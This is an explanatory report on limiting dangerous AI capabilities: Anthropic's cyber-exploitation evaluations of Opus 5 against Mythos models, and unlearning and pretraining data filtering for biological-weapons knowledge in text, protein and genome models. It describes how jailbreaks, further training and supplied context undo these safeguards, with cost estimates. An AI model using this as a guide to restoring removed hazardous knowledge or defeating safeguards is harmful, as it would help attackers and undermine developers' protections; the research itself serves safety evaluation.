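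The claim that the two models are nearly equal at finding flaws has a weaker basis than the claim about exploits. Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored on between 76% and 80% of OSS-Fuzz targets. The remaining fifth may simply be too hard for any current model, in which case the test cannot distinguish between models that are good at finding flaws. Anthropic also cites a Firefox test in which Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But in that test the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and partial progress means gaining control of a processor register, an early stage of exploitation.

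AISI found no clear gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models. It ran early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, and Anthropic reproduces its findings in the Opus 5 card. Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attacks on a company network called "The Last Ones", which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. A similar network called "Doing Life" has some basic defences, including anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it got less far than either Mythos model. On a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed it.

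AISI builds these networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who chains such weaknesses together probably needs less of the low-level memory work that the browser tests require. If so, leaving cyber tasks out of training (or whatever else caused the lag) held back one kind of exploitation but largely spared another, which is enough to take over a small, weakly defended network. CyScenarioBench, a set of attack simulations by the security company Irregular, differs from AISI's networks by including defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker. Opus 5 completed 33.7% of its challenges, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic used only nine challenges, so these differences are also imprecise.

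### Other explanations for the gap

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that Anthropic framed the difference as deliberate. Anthropic itself is more cautious. It says that it avoided cyber training and that Opus 5 remains behind on exploitation, but it does not say that avoiding the training caused the gap.

Model size could explain much of the gap. thezvi suspects that extra size helps most with the most complex and dangerous tasks and much less with everyday ones. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Claude Fable 5, the version of the Mythos 5 model that Anthropic sells with stricter safeguards, which is consistent with Opus 5 being a smaller model. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the release, reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture or training methods, so nobody outside the company can check.

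A small difference in general capability could also explain the exploit gap, without any difference in cyber training. Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Fable 5 scores 161 on Anthropic's own index of general capability, but the index averages many tests, and a small difference in reliability on long tasks could disappear in the average. If one failed step ruins an exploit, as in the earlier ten-step example, a model that is 11% less likely than another to succeed at each step would complete only about 31% as many exploits (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31), which is about the ratio of 4 to 13.

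Anthropic's announcement describes a roughly similar pattern in biology, though it mentions no policy of leaving biology tasks out of Opus 5's training. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on some automated tests, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger at long, autonomous research. If Opus 5 trails on long tasks even in a field where Anthropic reports no omission, weakness on long tasks probably explains some of its lag in exploitation too. But Opus 5 mostly kept up on AISI's networks, which also require long sequences of actions.

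Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training may account for part of the gap between it and Mythos 5, but only if Mythos 5 was trained on such tasks. Otherwise, both models had the same treatment. The cyber section of the Opus 5 card compares the two models at length but does not state whether Mythos 5's training included cyber tasks.

The earlier Mythos Preview makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview's cyber skill either, yet the model wrote full Firefox exploits about eight times as often as Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, Anthropic's statements about the two models mean that leaving out cyber tasks cannot explain this difference. The omission could have contributed only if "not explicitly trained" allowed for some security tasks in Mythos Preview's training that Anthropic later excluded from the Opus models. Beren's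 speculation that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on attacks would also fit the data.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their cyber training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of leaving cyber tasks out.

It is just as hard to establish how much leaving out cyber tasks hurts defenders. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, so the omission did not visibly hold back ordinary coding. But Anthropic did not test how well the model patches security flaws. It measured how often Opus 5's classifiers interrupt defensive work, which shows how much help the safeguards allow but not how good it is.

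### Delay or lasting separation

The additive model from the introduction shows how leaving cyber tasks out of training could delay dangerous ability. Suppose dangerous ability is *S* + *h*, where *S* is general skill and *h* is specialised skill, and the omission keeps *h* 15 points lower than it would otherwise be. If general skill rises by 5 points a month, the model reaches any given level of danger three months later. If the relation is closer to a product and the omission keeps *h* near zero, dangerous ability stays low even as general skill rises. The jump from 2 full exploits to 99 on ExploitBench seems to fit the sum better, assuming that Anthropic did leave cyber tasks out of both Opus models.

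The release dates also suggest a delay, of a few months on one measure and longer on others. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, three and a half months after it announced Mythos Preview. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench (10.1 against 9.9, though Anthropic ran five trials per flaw for one model and three for the other), but it had not caught up on Firefox or on full control in OSS-Fuzz.

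The Mythos line also improved. Anthropic reported on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published. A gap between two product lines can persist while both become more dangerous. For someone defending a hospital's network, the absolute skill of the model an attacker can use matters more than how far it trails Anthropic's best model.

The gap between the lines also closed three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic, the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. The summary of Opus 5's cyber results had included a statement that Anthropic did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks. The summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement, but this does not establish that the policy ended. If Anthropic kept leaving cyber tasks out of training, general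 improvement erased the lag within 60 days of Opus 5's release. If it put them back, the sudden improvement would be some of the best evidence that leaving them out had been limiting the models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

thezvi had predicted in July that staying at Opus size and not training on cyber "won't work for long", but could buy some time. Time is useful if defenders get more out of it than attackers. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, so programmers could use a flaw-finder close to the best available while the same model was still less good at turning flaws into attacks. That advantage shrinks if other developers deliberately train their models to be better at cyber work, because an attacker can choose the strongest model within reach. Anthropic did not rely on the lag alone. It kept classifiers on Opus 5 that block requests to write exploits.

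## Removing biological weapons knowledge from language models

Anthropic left cyber exercises out of the training of some Opus models, but apparently kept published text about security. For biological weapons, researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself, first by trying to erase it from finished models and later by removing the relevant text before training. Biology seems better suited to this than hacking because it depends more on specific facts. Developers also have a practical reason to try. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

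### A public test of dangerous knowledge

Researchers need a way to measure dangerous knowledge before they can show that they have removed it, but a public test that asked for real weapons instructions would itself be dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses substitute questions instead. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

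The questions test knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is part of the knowledge that is truly dangerous. For example, research on making known viruses more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model that knows nothing about that research probably knows little about designing new viruses. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

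The choice of questions also partly determines what legitimate users lose. The biology questions cover viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but judge that wide public access to this information has little value and could do harm. A method that lowers the WMDP score to the level of guessing therefore removes some knowledge that gene therapists use.

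### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method to accompany the test. One version of their paper calls it CUT, and later papers call it RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. RMU interferes with these numbers when the text is hazardous.

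The method needs a forget set of papers on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. On the forget set, training pushes the activations in a few layers towards a random direction, so that later layers receive something close to noise. On the retain set, training penalises any change from the original model's activations. Roughly,

loss = distance from the random direction on hazardous text + *α* × distance from the original activations on ordinary text

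Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small. A larger *α* protects ordinary abilities better but makes the forgetting weaker.

RMU takes fairly little compute because it changes few weights. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though a model stores different kinds of knowledge in overlapping representations. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that nobody can tell from the altered weights what the method has changed.

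Li and colleagues report that their method greatly reduced WMDP scores while mostly preserving general abilities, including in biology. Much of the evidence that these abilities were preserved comes from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, whose average can hide a large loss in one subject. If a model lost 30 percentage points in virology and nothing elsewhere, its average over equally weighted subjects would fall by only about half a point. Retain sets can be just as general. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer method with RMU using a retain set of Wikipedia text, which does little to protect advanced biology.

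Li and colleagues warn that unlearning inherently reduces a model's capabilities and may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. To address this, they propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists.

### What further training brought back

Li and colleagues presented evidence that neither adversarial prompts nor linear probes, which are simple statistical tools for detecting information in a model's activations, could recover the unlearned knowledge. Other researchers later recovered it with handwritten jailbreaks. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) then introduced a stricter test of whether the knowledge was gone.

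Deeb and Roger count a fact as unlearned only if the model's weights share no information with it, in the information-theoretic sense. If a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, its weights should be no different, apart from random variation, than if the true date had been 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so they unlearned a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the others. The retrained facts could not be used to infer the others, so any correct answers beyond guesswork must have come from information still in the weights.

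Deeb and Roger ran most of their tests on Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using RMU and two other unlearning methods. All three lowered the model's scores, but further training restored at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining when the unlearning had been mild enough to leave its other abilities nearly intact.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model originally scored 60% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. Recovering 88% of that accuracy means scoring about 53%. The model would then be 28 points above guessing, compared with 35 originally, so it would have regained about 80% of its knowledge. That is still far too much to count as removal, so these methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge.

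Deeb and Roger also found that some earlier tests of unlearning were too easy. Researchers sometimes teach a finished model new facts, such as made-up birthdays, and then try to make it forget them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that these facts are harder to recover than facts learned in pretraining, so these tests can make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be when used on real hazardous knowledge.

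Capabilities are hard to define, to remove without side effects, and to trace to particular training data, according to Wybitul's summary of *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and a paper by Cooper and colleagues. All three problems apply to biological weapons. No clear line separates vaccine research from weapons research, and a developer who cannot tell which documents taught a model something does not know what to put in the forget set. Jain and colleagues offer a further explanation, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can then remove the wrapper.

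*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that a new unlearning method produces lower WMDP scores than RMU on models with 8 billion and 34 billion parameters, with slightly better MMLU scores. But RMU also did well on these benchmarks, which don't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

### Deep Ignorance

A model cannot reveal information it never learned, but in 2024 Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining because the datasets are so large. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI and the research group EleutherAI trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their most compute-intensive filter added less than 1% to the compute needed to train a model.

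The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers related to the WMDP biology questions. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, and about 91% of the 410 million pretraining documents did. The second stage is a small language model trained to distinguish hazardous documents from ordinary biology. It classifies only the documents that the first stage flagged, which saves most of the computation.

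O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. Their "strong" filter skips the second stage and discards everything the word list flags, about 8% of pretraining documents. Their "weak" filter does the same for the main body of text, but uses both stages for a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of pretraining.

On a mixed set of test documents, the word list flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which also appear in harmless documents. When O'Brien and colleagues used both stages throughout and discarded only documents that the classifier rated as more likely hazardous than not, they lost 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed.

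All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of their training text to reach that total. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra practice with the format raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points each, so it did not close the gap.

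O'Brien and colleagues also had to repair the WMDP test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, and three other language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. The researchers made one version without those 405 questions and another in which the model rates each possible answer separately and cannot compare them. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

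| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when answers were rated separately. Filtering looked less effective on the multiple-choice version, where the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain the difference. If so, the version with separate ratings measures knowledge better.

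The general scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is better evidence that the filter did no harm than that it helped. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That was a sensible way to check for unintended damage, but it means that nobody measured how much less useful the filtered models would be to a virologist, and the terms on the word list suggest that the loss is probably large.

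The main advantage of filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout further training on hazardous-topic papers, which lasted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, like RMU. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

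The resistance has limits. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get, since an attacker would have to assemble a large collection of expert material more dangerous than the WMDP papers. They estimate that this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise. That would stop many individuals but probably not a state.

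Filtering gave almost no protection when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

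How much this weakness matters depends on how much the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a dangerous paper can also read it without a model. This is a good reply for the small models they tested, which can do little more than pick out an answer. It is less reassuring for a model that can explain the paper to a novice and suggest why an experiment failed.

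The weakness can be useful when a developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer could train a filtered model, keep the dual-use literature in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for verified researchers. This would partly answer the objection that filtering withholds knowledge from people who need it, though a model that looks up virology may be less helpful than one trained on it.

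O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology rather than only withholding knowledge. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the rewritten papers to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, perhaps because even false biology taught them to recognise plausible answers.

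### Anthropic's filter for weapons data

In the same month, Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to score every document for harmfulness, discarded those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples with and without the filter.

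Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction in harmful capability. Scores did not drop significantly on any of their tests of harmless abilities, which included ordinary chemistry and biology.

This is much weaker evidence than Deep Ignorance provides. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, and two thirds of that small margin remained after filtering. Some of the remainder may reflect guessable questions rather than knowledge, as with the original WMDP test in Deep Ignorance. Anthropic described the model's size only as "medium", and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the filtering's effect survives further training.

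Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that it is hard to choose a filter. They tried six ways of detecting harmful text, and the best on artificial test documents was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they used it to double-check the documents the smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. A developer may therefore not know whether a filter works until it has paid to train a model on the filtered data.

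### Filtering words instead of documents

Both experiments kept or discarded whole documents. Discarding a long article because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it, and keeping a mostly harmless document is risky if a model can learn from short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from quotations scattered through them. They propose filtering individual tokens (words or word fragments) instead.

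In pretraining, a model adjusts its weights after predicting each token. Rathi and Radford prevented this adjustment for unwanted tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still uses the unwanted token as context. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives it. An article about farming without soil can then stay in the data without its phrase about *E. coli* infections.

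A word such as "virus" may refer to biology or to computer security, so a list of forbidden words would not be enough. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. To produce the classifier's training examples, they used a tool that breaks down another model's activations into recognisable features, such as references to pharmaceutical research, and marked tokens that strongly activated several medical features.

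Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to show real weapons-related abilities, so they removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. The two subjects share so much vocabulary that separating them is a demanding test. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering harmed knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

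The effect also grew with model size. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers to health questions were also far worse, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

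The results on further training are more mixed. At the largest model size, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but document filtering raised the amount to only 1.5 times that for RMU. Deep Ignorance had found that document filtering beat other safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The two experiments used different models, subjects and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable. One plausible reason they differ is that medicine is a much broader subject than weapons-related virology, so a document filter leaves more of it behind. With every method Rathi and Radford tested, larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training, and this decline was fastest for RMU.

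When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, since a large model can learn the wanted subjects from the remaining data, but in their experiments this lowered performance in every area.

Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is an imprecise way to handle dual-use information, where a developer cares about what a particular user can get from the model rather than what the model knows. They still consider it the safer option for now, because jailbreaks and further training defeat the safeguards that developers add later. Better safeguards would weaken this argument. Like Li and colleagues, they suggest offering trusted users a full version of models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer could produce this version fairly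 cheaply by adding the missing material to the filtered model instead of training from scratch, but doing the same would still be expensive for an outsider.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. Maini and colleagues, and another team whose first author is also named Li, trained models on data without toxic or other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like in order to avoid it.

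O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity, a tendency to behave a certain way. Knowledge of how a particular virus mutates is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that is not trained on them cannot produce it. A propensity to insult people or comply with harmful requests needs no such information, because a model can learn insulting words from novels and news reports, and it learns to follow instructions from millions of harmless examples. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini's team, a few examples in the prompt brought out unwanted behaviour. The filtered models also did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

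O'Brien and colleagues proposed this explanation as a hypothesis after seeing their results, but Rathi and Radford's experiments give it some support. They trained their models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. A model without medical knowledge apparently needs only to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a familiar sentence is toxic. The model trained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

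Filtering a subject out of the training data also made the models worse at distinguishing topics within it. They could recognise medical text, but were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would have difficulty training such a model to answer questions about vaccines but refuse questions about pathogen design.

The distinction leaves out skills such as writing exploits, which are neither a set of facts nor a tendency. The jump in exploitation skill between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that this skill can grow with general ability even when a developer avoids training for it. In the introduction's additive model, filtering can reduce *h*, the specialised part of a dangerous ability, but not *S*, the general skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related gap. The tokens their classifier identifies as medical may not be those that contribute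 most to medical ability. In a post on removable modules, Anthropic also concedes that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

The significance of these experiments therefore depends partly on how much biological weapons work relies on facts and how much on skill. WMDP mostly tests facts. Someone trying to grow a pathogen also needs to work out why a culture has failed and what to change, and a strong model might help by applying general biology to the user's description. Filtering weapons-related papers out of the training data would not remove this help, and filtering out general biology would reduce the model's useful abilities far more than any of these experiments measured.

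### Frontier models that search and reason

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it answered half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly. By contrast, Wybitul cites a 2025 study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists in tacit knowledge, the practical kind that experts rarely write down. The Deep Ignorance models also had no chat training, could not process images, and answered single questions rather than carrying out long tasks. The experiments show that filtering can keep a small model from learning certain facts, but they give little evidence of how much a filtered frontier model would still help an attacker.

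It is unclear whether filtering works better or worse on larger models. It became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous abilities from the few passages that a filter misses. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of Deep Ignorance's 410 million documents was hazardous. A filter that caught 98% of the hazardous documents would miss about 8,000. A larger model might learn a good deal from these even if a small one learned little.

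Search is the more obvious problem. A model that can look up papers on the web can find much of the missing text, and the better it reasons, the more it can do with what it finds. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien, a lead researcher on Deep Ignorance, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He concedes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve, and writes that open-weight models also need protection against reasoning about dangerous material supplied in the prompt.

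Rathi and Radford are somewhat more optimistic. They argue that a filtered model would have to reason at length about material it had never learned, and that this reasoning, written out, would give a safety classifier far more to detect than a short answer from memory. The argument is plausible only for a model on a developer's own servers, where the classifier stays in place.

A more convincing test would compare two frontier models, one trained on filtered data and one not, as they help novices with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Both models would be able to search the web. Such a test would be expensive, since pretraining the Deep Ignorance models, which were far below the frontier, required a $476,000 computing contract.

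Large companies could afford to filter training data, and some already do. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model it released that year. But Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that such companies avoid revealing details of pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it evaluated the results.

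## Filtering the training data of protein and genome models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text, and their training data is much easier to filter. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove the sequences of all viruses, or only of those that infect people, with few errors. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so filtering has become the main safeguard.

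### What the models learn

Biologists write proteins, which are chains of amino acids, as strings of letters from an alphabet of 20, and DNA as strings from an alphabet of four. Protein and genome language models train on millions of these strings by predicting letters that are hidden or that come next. The strings don't come with labels describing what each protein does. But an organism with a badly broken protein tends to leave no descendants, so the databases mostly contain versions that work. A model that predicts them well has learned something about which changes a protein can undergo and still work.

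Researchers use this to estimate the effect of a mutation. They hide one position in a protein and compare the probabilities that the model gives to two letters:

score = log *P*(mutated letter) − log *P*(original letter)

If the model gives the original letter a probability of 0.30 and the mutated one 0.003, the score is about −4.6, which suggests the mutation does damage. For a viral protein, such scores could help a vaccine designer anticipate new variants or help someone alter a virus without disabling it. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that limiting these models' abilities with viruses may hold back vaccine design, but they do not measure the loss.

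### Evo 2 and the excluded viruses

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built the genome model Evo 2 with NVIDIA and several universities. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life and published the weights, code and data. For safety reasons, they excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants).

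Evo 2's developers filtered viruses in the training data by host, keeping bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and which doctors might use against antibiotic-resistant infections. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post about the model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 bacteriophages designed with a further-trained version worked in the laboratory, so filtering by host preserved at least one beneficial use. The post also states that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions for human viruses, and that its attempts at proteins from pathogenic viruses were "effectively random".

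Black and colleagues tested whether further training could undo the exclusion. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people, and a second copy on 181 bacteriophage genomes as a control. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing among. Guessing at random among the four genetic letters gives a perplexity of 4.

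The original model's perplexity on the 110 genomes was 3.84, barely better than guessing, and retraining lowered it to 2.16. On 12 viruses held back from the retraining, perplexity fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. The retrained control model reached 3.73 on the same 12, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was on genomes used in the retraining.

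A second test gave somewhat better evidence that an ability had returned. Black and colleagues tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. No version of the model had trained on that virus. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, the retrained model ranked them correctly about 59% of the time, while the original and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, a specialised tool, managed about 80%, so on this task the retrained model would not help anyone who could already use EVEscape. Black and colleagues did not test whether retraining helped the model write viral sequences. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made it look weaker than it is.

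In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) retrained the same model on more data. They compared its mutation scores with laboratory measurements for human viruses, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Retraining took about 29 hours on one high-end chip and raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. The correlation is still weak, and Wei and colleagues do not consider the model a real-world threat.

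A linear probe fitted to the original Evo 2 model's activations also found some signal without any retraining, reaching 0.159. But a probe on Llama 3.1, a text model that had never trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10, so much of the signal probably came from the 5,600 labelled mutations used to fit the probe. Evo 2 contributed some of the signal, but less than the headline figure suggests.

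Neither team could compare the retrained model with an Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, because no such model was available. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as a stand-in, but it is a protein model with a different design and different training data. It is therefore unclear how much of the capability lost to filtering was restored by retraining. Retraining restored nearly all of it if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.17 on the mutation test, but only about a third if it would have scored 0.40.

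### A study with an unfiltered control

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, at AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, made this comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained models with the ESM-2 design from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences and others on filtered versions of it.

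| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

About four fifths of what the widest filter removed was proteins from non-viral organisms that matched a viral protein at 30% or more of the compared positions. Because training the largest models was expensive, they were trained only on the full data and on the data left by each of the two widest filters.

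Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models predict hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds. The table shows how the filter for all viruses changed the results on viral proteins, compared with the unfiltered model of the same size. The error is in nats, a logarithmic unit, and higher is worse.

| Parameters | Change in error on hidden amino acids | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects |
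|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats means the model gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. For mutation effects, only the declines at the two largest model sizes were statistically significant. Precision on the folding task fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

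Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The gap in error between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped at 150,000 steps. The original ESM-2 was trained for 500,000 steps, so longer training would probably have increased the measured effect.

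The filter barely affected performance on proteins from other organisms. The error in predicting hidden amino acids stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and the largest filtered models were slightly better at the folding task. A researcher designing an industrial enzyme would hardly notice the difference, but a vaccine designer would, because the filter was meant to remove every ability with viral proteins. It distinguishes viruses from everything else very well, but it cannot distinguish protective work on a virus from dangerous work.

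The loss was also uneven among viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added error in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than half of the average drop in performance at predicting mutation effects. The correlation fell by only 0.018 on nine sets of measurements from the influenza family. In the 650-million-parameter model, error rose by 0.361 nats for human viruses outside the official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by 0.070 for listed pathogens other than influenza A and by 0.008 for influenza A.

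This is a problem for a safeguard, because governments worry most about the listed pathogens. The likely reason is that a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and filtering tended to reduce performance more on the viral families they had predicted better. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 models are relatively poor with viral proteins, so the same filter might remove more from a model design that handles those proteins better.

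### The cost of restoring the ability

Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Average performance at predicting hidden amino acids and mutation effects returned to the unfiltered model's level at every model size. This took at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the original training. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or $47 to $79 at the rental price they assumed. Recovering performance on mutation effects alone took about a third of that computation.

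Performance on a few individual tests did not recover fully, and retraining slightly worsened the 650-million-parameter model's predictions for non-viral proteins, by up to 0.026 nats, but neither effect would hinder an attacker much.

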